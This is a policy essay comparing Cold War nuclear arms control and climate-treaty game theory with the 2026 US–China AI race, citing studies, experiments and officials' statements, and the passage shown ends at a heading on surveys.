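In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. American intelligence soon predicted that the Soviets might have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind.

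The United States was actually ahead. In September 1961, photographs from the first American spy satellites led analysts to cut their estimate of Soviet missiles to between 10 and 25, and the true number of launch pads was probably four. By then the United States had committed to a large program that eventually produced 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 submarines carrying 656 more missiles. Robert McNamara, who was secretary of defense for most of that time, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known what the Soviets were planning.

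Khrushchev exaggerated the strength of a weak nuclear force to deter an attack, but this frightened the United States into building a strong one. He then tried to make up for the real American lead by sending missiles to Cuba. Although the American spending was based on a wrong estimate, its consequences were as serious as if the estimate had been right. Better information eventually helped, but it came too late for the decisions it might have changed, and by then the armed forces, manufacturers and members of Congress had a stake in the program.

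### Arsenals kept growing

If a few hundred surviving warheads were enough to deter an attack, both countries could have stopped building more in the 1960s. According to U.S. Department of Energy figures, the American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967 and fell to 26,008 by 1970. The Soviet stockpile grew from about 1,600 in 1960 to 11,600 in 1970 and 39,000 in 1985. According to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), the world total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986. The notes from Maryland date mutual deterrence from 1968, so the Soviet arsenal more than tripled after each side could already destroy the other.

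Some of this growth was meant to keep retaliation secure, since a country that expects to lose most of its missiles has a reason to buy more. But both sides also aimed at each other's weapons, so each new Soviet silo gave American planners another target. From 1970 the United States deployed missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different place, and the Soviet Union followed. A missile with ten warheads can aim two at each of five silos. If each warhead has an even chance of destroying its target, that one missile will destroy an average of 3.75 of the other side's missiles. On paper, attacking first became more attractive, and neither side wanted to risk losing its missiles by waiting.

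### SALT I and the ABM Treaty

In May 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first two agreements to limit these forces, at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). An interim agreement froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with 100 interceptors at each. In 1974, the two countries lowered the limit to one site each.

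The ABM Treaty is the best evidence that leaders acted on the logic of mutual destruction. If a country could defend its cities against the missiles its rival had left after a first strike, it could strike first and survive. The rival would therefore have to build more missiles to get through. When American officials explained this in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, objected that defense was moral and offense immoral. Five years later, both governments signed the treaty and agreed to leave almost all of their people undefended.

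Schelling had described this kind of cooperation in advance in his 1960 essay *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, which the journal *Dædalus* reprinted in 2005. He argued that working with an enemy to prevent surprise attack could improve a country's own military position, so a government could take part without giving up its defense policy or trusting the other side's intentions.

Two other conditions had changed since 1946. The forces were now roughly equal, with more launchers on the Soviet side and more warheads on the American, so a freeze would not leave either side permanently behind. Both countries also had satellites that could count silos and submarines without inspectors on the ground, and the two agreements forbade interference with these satellites.

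The deal was also limited to what satellites could verify. They could count launchers, but they could not count the warheads inside a missile or measure its accuracy. SALT I limited launchers, and the competition moved to warheads and accuracy. Missile defense may also have been easy to give up because the systems of the time were expensive and unlikely to work. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, when it was more interested in defenses and less worried about Russia.

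### Did leaders believe in the nuclear revolution?

Jervis, whose work on the security dilemma shaped the debate about arms races, also became the best-known defender of the theory of the nuclear revolution. According to this theory, the main reasons for military competition disappear once both sides have a secure second-strike capability, because neither can win a war, conquest is too dangerous, and additional weapons have no use. Powerful states should then feel fairly safe and stop racing.

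Nuclear rivals kept competing, and critics think the theory of the nuclear revolution is wrong about why. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) that mutual destruction may not stay certain. A state with a secure force has to worry that better sensors and more accurate missiles will make that force vulnerable, and it may hope to use the same technologies to escape its own vulnerability, so it is reasonable for it to compete. In 2006 they had published a model of a surprise American attack on Russia's forces at the time, in which the attack had a good chance of destroying every long-range weapon Russia had.

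Brendan Green makes a related case about the 1970s in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020). Many American officials doubted that the nuclear balance was stable and looked for advantages that might matter in a crisis. In Green's account, they also used arms control, including SALT I, partly to compete. Limits on the number of launchers suited the United States because they shifted the competition toward accuracy and other technologies in which it was ahead.

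Jervis had already answered much of this criticism in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), which accepted that American policy often ignored mutual vulnerability and argued that the policy was mistaken. The evidence better supports the theory's predictions about how the superpowers would behave toward each other. They never fought each other directly and had few severe crises after 1962. Charles Glaser, another defender of the theory, has argued that trying to limit the damage from a large nuclear arsenal is close to hopeless. If an attack destroys 99 percent of 4,000 warheads, the remaining 40 could destroy 40 cities. Glaser sees the extra weapons as evidence that states often choose bad policies, because of pressure from their own armed forces or because they misread their rivals.

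The defenders are more convincing about the use of nuclear weapons. No leader was ever confident enough in calculations of a successful first strike to try one, even when the other side had few weapons. Fearon extends this point to AI, arguing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even AGI would not make such a strike reliable. But the critics are more convincing about the buildup of weapons, since governments spent enormous sums seeking an advantage. They were still racing even if, as Glaser thinks, there was no advantage to find. A country with a small arsenal can also be less confident that enough of its warheads would survive a first strike to retaliate.

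### Arms control at the end of 2026

The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, expired on schedule on February 5, 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023 over American support for Ukraine.

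Putin had offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump turned him down. His administration objected that the treaty left out China's growing arsenal and, as Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports, Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Some restraint outlasted the treaty. The day it ended, the two countries agreed to restore high-level contact between their armed forces, and Russia said it would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. On the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By late September the Kremlin's spokesman was saying that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday".

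On November 19, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping held their first three-way meeting, in Shenzhen. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had in 1985, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration contained no steps toward limiting arsenals. A week later, the Russian news report *Ушаков* (Bashinform, 2026) quoted Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov as saying that the three countries had not yet scheduled separate talks on nuclear risks. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball called the outcome useful but "woefully insufficient", and pointed out that the three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since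 2010 without tangible results.

The same agreement can be safe for one country and dangerous for another, as China's position shows. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier, and had deployed perhaps 34 of them. The United States has about 3,700 usable warheads and Russia about 4,400. *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START*, an analysis from the Polish defense website Portal Obronny, argues that a freeze would make China's inferiority permanent and that inspections would show its rivals where to aim. A country with thousands of warheads can reveal a good deal about them and still retaliate after an attack. China relies more on concealment, so the openness needed to verify an agreement may weaken its ability to retaliate.

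The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* reports that the United States and Russia still carry out a range of measures negotiated during the Cold War to reduce nuclear risk. They warn each other before launching certain missiles, and both run centers that are open around the clock. On September 11, 2001, the Americans used theirs to assure Moscow that their military alert was not directed at Russia. Such measures require little from either side, and neither has to give up a weapon. Meanwhile, all nine nuclear-armed states are modernizing their forces. Kristensen and Korda put the number of usable warheads at 9,745, roughly 130 more than a year before. The total including retired warheads is falling only because the United States and Russia are still dismantling retired ones.

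### What the danger restrained

Fear of nuclear war is a good explanation for why leaders were cautious in crises, but it is hard to say how much of the peace it accounts for, because there was only one Cold War and luck played some part in the result. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A secure second-strike capability deters a government that thinks it can gain by attacking, but it gives little protection against one that wrongly believes an attack has already begun.

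The superpowers also cooperated to keep other countries from getting the bomb. They drafted much of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 together. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The superpowers shared an interest in protecting their advantage over everyone else, and the treaty set no date for them to give up their own weapons.

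Mutual danger did much less to stop the United States and the Soviet Union from building nuclear weapons. By 1970 each could destroy the other, and this remained true during the agreements of 1972, the tensions of the early 1980s and the deep cuts that followed. Because the danger hardly changed, it cannot explain such large changes in cooperation. Kristensen and colleagues find that most of the fall in the world's arsenals since 1986 happened in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed and the two sides had much less to compete over.

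## Why is climate cooperation weak when the harm is shared?

A nuclear war would start with a decision by one of a few governments, which could expect retaliation within the hour. Climate change comes from fuel that billions of people burn, and much of the harm occurs decades later and in other countries. Governments have negotiated about it since adopting the UN climate convention in 1992. Almost all of them have joined the resulting agreements, which require little of their members.

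### Emission cuts as a public good

Economists call a stable climate a public good because nobody can stop others from benefiting from it, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, so a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit.

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculated how little a country would cut its emissions if it considered only its own interests. Suppose each ton emitted does $25 of damage worldwide, and a country with a tenth of the world economy suffers a tenth of that damage. The country loses $2.50 from each ton it emits, so it will make only cuts that cost less than $2.50 a ton, even though the world would gain from any cut that costs less than $25. Ten such countries acting separately would price carbon at a tenth of the damage it does. For countries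 of different sizes, the fraction is the sum of the squares of their shares of the world economy, which Nordhaus puts at about 12 percent.

### A coalition of four

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty, so it has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party finds it worthwhile to keep. In the version of the theory set out by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), members choose whatever is best for the members as a group, and outsiders look after themselves. The agreement is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

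In a simple model, 100 identical countries can each make one emission cut. A cut costs the country that makes it 3.5 and gives every country, including that one, a benefit of 1. A country that cuts alone loses 2.5, so without an agreement no country cuts and each gets 0. If all 100 cut, each gets 100 − 3.5 = 96.5.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
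|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 4 |
| 100 | 96.5 | – | 99 |

A coalition of three would not cut emissions, because each cut would cost 3.5 and bring the three members a combined benefit of only 3. With four members, each cut brings the group 4, so they all cut. If one leaves, the other three stop cutting, and the one that left loses its net gain of 0.5. In a coalition of five, a member can leave and the other four will keep cutting. The member that leaves saves 3.5 and loses only 1, and the same is true in any larger coalition. Only a coalition of four, therefore, both makes cuts and holds together. It produces a total gain of 386 for the world, or 4 percent of the 9,650 that full cooperation would bring.

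The coalition would still have four members if there were 200 countries. If climate change were twice as harmful, so that each cut gave every country 2, the coalition would shrink to two, because two members would be enough to make cutting worthwhile. Greater shared harm helps only once a country gains more than 3.5 from its own cut, and it would then cut without a treaty.

In FAO's example, ten countries choose how much to cut emissions. An agreement among three of them is stable and raises the world's total benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, compared with 200,000 under full cooperation. Other versions of the model can produce large coalitions, but when many countries are involved, this happens only if they have little to gain from cooperating. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) repeats the standard finding that only two or three countries typically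 join without extra incentives. When countries differ, large coalitions can form, but mostly with members that contribute little.

Outsiders in all these examples are only free riders, because members still do better than they would with no agreement. Large agreements fail because leaving is profitable, even though nobody fears being dominated.

Countries deal with each other repeatedly, so in principle they could punish a free rider, as players do in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. But within a climate agreement, the obvious punishment is to emit more. As Nordhaus points out, this also hurts the countries that punish, and it is hard to believe that a hundred governments would give up on the climate because one had cheated.

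### Can the fear of disaster do better?

The model above treats climate damage as gradual, with each emissions cut reducing it a little. People might cooperate more readily to avoid a sudden disaster, since one more contribution could be enough to prevent it.

*The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) tested whether groups of six students would pay enough to avoid a possible shared loss. Each student had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group paid in at least €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 percent chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the version of the game. Ten groups played each version. Five reached the target at 90 percent risk, one at 50 percent and none at 10 percent.

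A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody paid, each student would keep an average of €4 at the 90 percent risk, €20 at the middle risk and €36 at the lowest. Only the 90 percent risk gave the group a clear reason to pay, and half the groups facing it still failed, though they came close.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) studies what happens when people do not know where the danger begins. Its experiment divided 400 students into 40 groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips, up to ten at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each, plus €20 that could not be spent on chips. Each chip bought paid every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was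 binding.

When the students knew that the threshold was 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. All ten groups avoided it when the threshold was certain but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all 20 groups suffered the loss, whether or not they knew how large it would be. Sixteen bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four had at most a 20 percent chance and were unlucky. When the threshold was uncertain and the loss was fixed at €15, students proposed on average that their group buy 166 chips, while the average group pledged 158 and bought 77.

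When the threshold is known to be 150 and everyone else has bought 15 chips, a student who buys 14 saves €1 but loses more than €15. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip in that range lowers the risk of disaster by only one percentage point. That reduction is worth €0.15 to each student, and the chip also pays each of them €0.05. The buyer therefore gets back €0.20 for €1, although the group of ten gets €2 in total. The uncertainty turns a coordination game, similar to the stag hunt, back into a prisoner's dilemma.

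A little uncertainty about the threshold doesn't harm cooperation. If the threshold lay within a range of only ten chips, each chip would lower the risk by ten percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to its buyer. Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* reports a later experiment in which behavior changed sharply around the point where theory predicted that cooperation would break down. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarizes evidence that people contribute more when they know a dangerous threshold exists, even if they don't know where, than when there isn't one.

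The players were students who all faced the same costs and played for small sums. Still, the pattern resembles what governments did at Copenhagen in 2009, when they agreed to keep warming below 2°C and then pledged cuts too small to meet that goal. Everyone can agree that a disaster would be terrible and still do too little to prevent it, because nobody knows which contribution will matter.

### Making it costly to stay out

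If protecting the climate gives countries too little reason to join a treaty, the treaty can include other incentives. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, banned its members from trading those chemicals with non-members. Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that such sanctions can turn the decision to join into a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do.

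In the 100-country example, suppose each member restricts trade with outsiders, which costs every outsider 0.05 per member. Joining still costs a country 2.5 on balance, but now spares it a trade loss of 0.05 for every existing member. Once there are more than 50 members, every outsider is better off joining. With all 100 inside, a country that left would get 94.05 instead of 96.5. The old coalition of four is also stable, so the countries need some way to get membership above 50.

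Every UN member eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has stopped making almost all of the chemicals the treaty banned. The trade restrictions were only part of the reason. American officials estimated at the time that the United States would gain from cutting these chemicals even if no other country did, because a thinner ozone layer causes skin cancer and substitutes were fairly cheap. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to take part. Barrett thinks these payments mainly replaced the problem of getting poorer countries to take part with the problem of getting rich countries to pay.

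Nordhaus proposed a similar arrangement for the climate. Members of a climate club would keep their domestic carbon price above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. In one of his calculations, all the other rich countries have joined and the agreed price is $25 a ton. The United States would be $8.2 billion a year better off staying out if there were no tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off joining if the tariff were 4 percent. Most of that change comes from trade, because the United States would collect tariffs as a member and pay them as an outsider.

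Nordhaus then modeled the choices of 15 countries and regions at four carbon prices and 11 tariff rates. None joined without a tariff.

| Minimum carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if everyone joins | How many join |
|---|---|---|
| $25 | 18% | 9 of 15 with a 1% tariff |
| $50 | 36% | 13 of 15 with a 6% tariff |
| $100 | 72% | Fewer than 15 even with a 10% tariff |

At $25, a 3 percent tariff was enough to achieve all possible gains. At $100, most regions preferred paying the tariff to joining at all but the highest rates, and because few joined, few charged it. Small penalties can therefore support moderate cuts, but not the deep ones needed to stop warming.

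Nordhaus also assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs of their own, which is hard to believe after the American trade war with China that began in 2018. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warned that trade restrictions strong enough to work might lack credibility and legitimacy. The closest existing measure is the European Union's border charge on the carbon in imported steel, cement and a few other goods, which applies to imports from January 2026. Nordhaus had examined such charges and thought they would do little to make countries join, because most emissions come from things that countries do not export.

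### Is free riding the right explanation?

The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in their 2020 article *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that the main obstacle to climate cooperation is domestic politics. Climate policy benefits some groups, such as wind turbine makers, and hurts others, such as coal miners and oil companies. In their view, a country's policy depends on which side is stronger. If free riding were the main problem, they argued, governments would make their cuts depend on what other countries did, and would do little without a treaty to restrain free riders. They found neither pattern. The European Union, for example, opened its carbon market in 2005, four years after the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emission limits.

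In *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied that standard models of free riding imply neither pattern, so the evidence cannot count against them. The models described above support this. In Nordhaus's model, a self-interested country makes some cuts without any treaty. In FAO's example, each outsider cuts by 40 units however much the others cut.

This reply preserves the theory but makes it harder to test, because a government that does a little on its own could be either free riding or giving in to its coal industry. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, answered that evidence for free riding was still missing. Direct tests are rare. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* compares the emission cuts pledged by the rest of the world with those pledged by the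 United States, and describes itself as probably the first empirical evidence on the question. Even a high ratio of foreign to American pledged cuts would not prove that the American pledges caused the others, since many countries might have made the same pledges anyway.

Free riding and domestic politics are compatible explanations. The United States joined the Paris Agreement of 2015 under Barack Obama, left under Donald Trump, rejoined under Joe Biden and left again under Trump. Domestic politics can explain these reversals but free riding cannot, because the country's share of the world's climate damage hardly changed in those ten years. Free riding may still explain why even willing governments do so much less than would be best for the world. If Aklin and Mildenberger are right, though, distrust between states was never the main problem, so the weakness of climate agreements is poor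 evidence of how states behave when they distrust each other.

Early action can also encourage others. Melnick models a world in which some countries free ride while others follow the first to act. Countries that act early can, for example, make technology cheaper for others. German and other subsidies created a market for solar panels, Chinese factories expanded to supply it, and the panels became about 90 percent cheaper during the 2010s, which helped countries that had paid nothing toward the subsidies.

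### Uneven harm

The theory so far has mostly assumed identical countries, but climate change affects countries differently, so it is only partly a mutual harm. A low-lying island state could lose most of its land. Hot, poor countries are likely to suffer more than cool, rich ones, and Russia may get longer growing seasons and easier Arctic shipping, but also melting permafrost. A country that depends on oil exports could lose more from successful climate policy than from several decades of warming. The harm also falls mainly on people who are young or not yet born, while today's voters pay for emissions cuts.

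A country that suffers more from climate change does not necessarily cooperate more. India expects heavy damage and gained from every version of the climate club that Nordhaus modeled. But its economy relies on coal, which makes emissions cuts expensive, and it joined in only 53 percent of the versions with a tariff, compared with 83 percent for the European Union.

### The Paris Agreement in late 2026

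Under the Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Nordhaus argued in Foreign Affairs' *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020) that voluntary arrangements like this invite free riding. They are also easy to join. The second American withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026, leaving 194 parties, including the European Union. The only other countries outside the agreement were Iran, Libya and Yemen. Trump had also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 climate convention. No other country left the Paris Agreement with the United States, which counts against the idea that one large defection will make a voluntary agreement collapse.

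In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected that the world would warm by about 2.8°C this century under existing policies, and by 2.3 to 2.5°C if governments did everything they had promised. The Paris Agreement's goal is to stay well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. Projections have fallen from between 3 and 3.5°C when governments adopted the agreement, but nobody knows how much of the drop is due to it. In *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, Keohane and Victor (2016) described what governments had achieved as shallow coordination, and thought that the deep cooperation needed to stop warming would be much harder to organize.

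### Does visible damage make cooperation easier?

*Why AGI is not like climate change* gives no evidence for its claim that visible damage turns the climate dilemma into a stag hunt, or for its similar claim about overfishing. The theory of climate agreements offers only limited support. In the 100-country example, doubling the harm made the stable coalition smaller. In Nordhaus's version with identical countries, the harm from carbon does not affect the size of a stable coalition. Each country would do more as the harm grew, but would still be tempted to leave the rest to others. Visible damage could help more if it showed where a dangerous threshold lay, since Barrett and Dannenberg's groups cooperated well when they knew the threshold. A heat wave or a flood seldom shows this so precisely.

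Fishing is a better example of visible damage leading to a solution. Barrett notes that the depletion of coastal fisheries helped persuade governments to extend their territorial waters. Iceland extended its fishing limit in steps from three miles to 200 between 1930 and 1975, which let it keep foreign boats out and manage the stock better. But this worked by giving one country control of the fish, and no country can control its own share of the atmosphere. Fish stocks can also recover within years if fishing stops, whereas much of the carbon dioxide already in the air will stay there for centuries, so cutting emissions after a disaster will not undo the warming that contributed to it.

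The response to ozone depletion is the best evidence that shared harm leads countries to cooperate. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals responsible, and they tightened the limits as the evidence improved. However, the cuts were cheap, and the protocol penalized countries that stayed out.

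The climate record is much less encouraging. The year 2024 was the hottest ever measured and the first to average more than 1.5°C above preindustrial levels. The following January, while fires were destroying parts of Los Angeles, Trump ordered the second American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached another record in 2025. Cooperation might have been even weaker without the visible damage, but falling costs explain the progress at least as well. If the cost of a cut in the 100-country example fell from 3.5 to less than 1, every country would make it without a treaty, whether or not it was worried about the climate.

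## Who believes the AI race can be won, and what do they expect to win?

Some influential people expect a country to dominate the world through AI, whereas nobody expects to dominate it by emitting the most carbon dioxide. Donald Trump said in Ireland in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (WYSO, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would become the ruler of the world.

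Neither explained what the winner would get. People who are more specific usually mean military or economic dominance, or the power to shape the world after AGI. The difference matters for cooperation, because two countries can share a market but cannot both have a decisive military lead.

### Military dominance

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner gives the most detailed argument that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive in war. He compares it to the lead of 20 to 30 years in weapons that an American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. By his account, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a much shorter lead in superintelligence could be just as decisive because billions of automated researchers would fit a century of military progress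 into less than a decade. He also expects the leader to be able to disarm a nuclear rival by finding its submarines, sabotaging its missiles with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for each missile. That would take away the rival's secure second strike, though Fearon doubts that AGI could do it.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took a similar view in November 2024. Its top recommendation was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, as quoted in AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025). Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, but the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that the commission's long report contained almost no evidence of this.

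Scott Bessent, Trump's treasury secretary, said of the AI race on September 8, 2026, that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," and that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. According to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*, he appeared to be addressing Americans who object to data centers near their homes. His words may therefore be better evidence of what he thought would persuade them than of what he expects.

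In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the AI company Anthropic describes a more limited military prize. It considers what would have happened if a Chinese company had been first to build a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. The Chinese government could have used the model against American infrastructure before anyone else had one like it. That advantage would be serious, but it could disappear when others caught up.

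Chinese officials have the same worry about American models. In September 2026, Chen Yixin, the head of China's main spy agency, singled out models from OpenAI and Anthropic as a threat to the country's critical infrastructure, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

### Economic dominance

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. It opens by predicting that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". If businesses around the world build on American chips and models, American companies collect the revenue and their technical standards become hard to replace. The plan therefore promotes American AI exports as well as AI research.

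Aschenbrenner expects a much larger economic prize. He thinks the leading economy might grow by tens of percent a year if AI and robots could do nearly all work. An economy growing at 30 percent a year would be almost 14 times as large after a decade, while one growing at 3 percent would be about a third larger. The leader could then outproduce its rival in everything, including weapons, which would also give it a military advantage.

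Chinese companies hope for large rewards too. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described three stages on the way to superintelligence: AI learns from people, then acts on their behalf, then improves itself and surpasses them. He treated AGI as a certainty and only a starting point. He also predicted that the world might end up with five or six giant cloud computing platforms, and Alibaba could own one of them without driving out every American company. It had already committed 380 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, over three years to AI and cloud infrastructure.

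Anthropic also rejects the idea of a single finish line, even though it wants the United States to lead. Its policy paper divides the competition into four areas: how capable the models are, how they are used at home, how far they spread abroad, and how politically stable each country remains as its economy changes. A country with slightly weaker models could still come out ahead by using them more widely. This view is close to Scharre's "adoption competition", in which falling behind hurts a country but isn't necessarily permanent.

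### The power to shape the world after AGI

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the most ambitious prize. He hoped that a coalition of democracies would use AI to gain military superiority, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined. At best, he thought, this might bring about an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the year when the Soviet Union collapsed and the United States became the only superpower.

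Much of the argument for winning is about what would happen if the other side won. Aschenbrenner fears that a dictator with an obedient robot army and police force could never fall to a coup or a revolt. Anthropic similarly argues that surveillance and repression, which have always required the cooperation of many people, might not in future. Someone can want to win for these reasons without planning to dominate anyone. The winner's prize is the difference in value between coming first and coming second, so fear of losing increases it just as ambition does.

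People who believe in this prize often believe it is dangerous too. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, expects humanity to receive "almost unimaginable power" and doubts that its institutions are mature enough to handle it. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the US Marine Corps University's website, urges the "Free World" to win the race to AGI, but accepts that a winner who then built superintelligence would still face existential risks.

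### What China's leaders have said they want

China's government has wanted to lead in AI since at least 2017, when a national plan called the technology "a new focus of international competition". The plan aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. More recent plans concentrate on putting AI to use. The AI+ Initiative of August 2025 aims for 70 percent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. These are industrial policy targets, and a country could meet them without building AGI.

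*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) explains why Beijing may see less urgency than Silicon Valley. American companies are trying to get AI to build better AI, and some of their leaders think this could soon make progress accelerate out of control. Chinese companies are working on the same thing, but they have less computing power and believe such an acceleration is far away. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, so they concentrate on adopting AI and securing supply chains. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argued in 2025 that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to AGI, and that American talk of such a race was dangerous.

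A country that does not expect AGI soon has less to fear from losing a race to it, but also less reason to slow down. Chan observes that Chinese companies are trying to move faster to narrow the gap with American models, and asks why they would agree to a slowdown if they don't think a crisis is near. Not all Chinese companies put adoption first. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its goal was AGI and that China could not remain a follower forever.

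In 2026, President Xi Jinping has urged caution about AI while resisting American control of it. In July he said the world must keep AI under human control, but he opposed "placing one country’s security over that of others", according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). The same month, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members, including Russia and Pakistan. Xi repeated the call for human control at the White House on September 24. Xinhua's *Xi says China, US have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that he told Trump the two countries should not guard against each other. These positions suit a country that is slightly behind and under American export controls, so they are weak evidence of what China would do with a lead.

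### Trump's case against slowing down

On May 21, 2026, Trump called off the signing of an order on AI a few hours before the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of the US lead. "We’re leading China, we’re leading everybody," he said, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Two weeks later he signed a milder version, under which companies can volunteer powerful new models for government testing 30 days before release. The earlier draft had asked for 90 days.

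Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Elon Musk and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman agreed. Trump responded that the warnings were exaggerated. He also argued that winning would itself help with the risks, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). If that were true, racing would reduce the danger. House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted that AI needed some safety measures but warned that if Congress rushed to regulate it, "we will lose the race to China".

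Trump then told the UN General Assembly that his administration would "only encourage super intelligence", as quoted in Mint's *Trump's no ‘guardrails’ to Xi ‘human control’*. Trump now uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, so this was not necessarily a commitment to build AI far beyond human ability. On the day of Xi's visit, he wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026).

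Bessent's example shows that someone can believe the AI race offers a large prize and still talk to the rival. In June, he was reported as saying that China getting ahead is America's biggest risk on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). But he has also favored modest, voluntary safety measures, and in September he met his Chinese counterpart to arrange the AI dialogue that the two governments then announced.

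*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a way to slow AI development without giving up the American lead. Companies in democracies would coordinate first, followed by an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The essay also supports keeping the most advanced chips from China. In response, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook.

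### What surveys show

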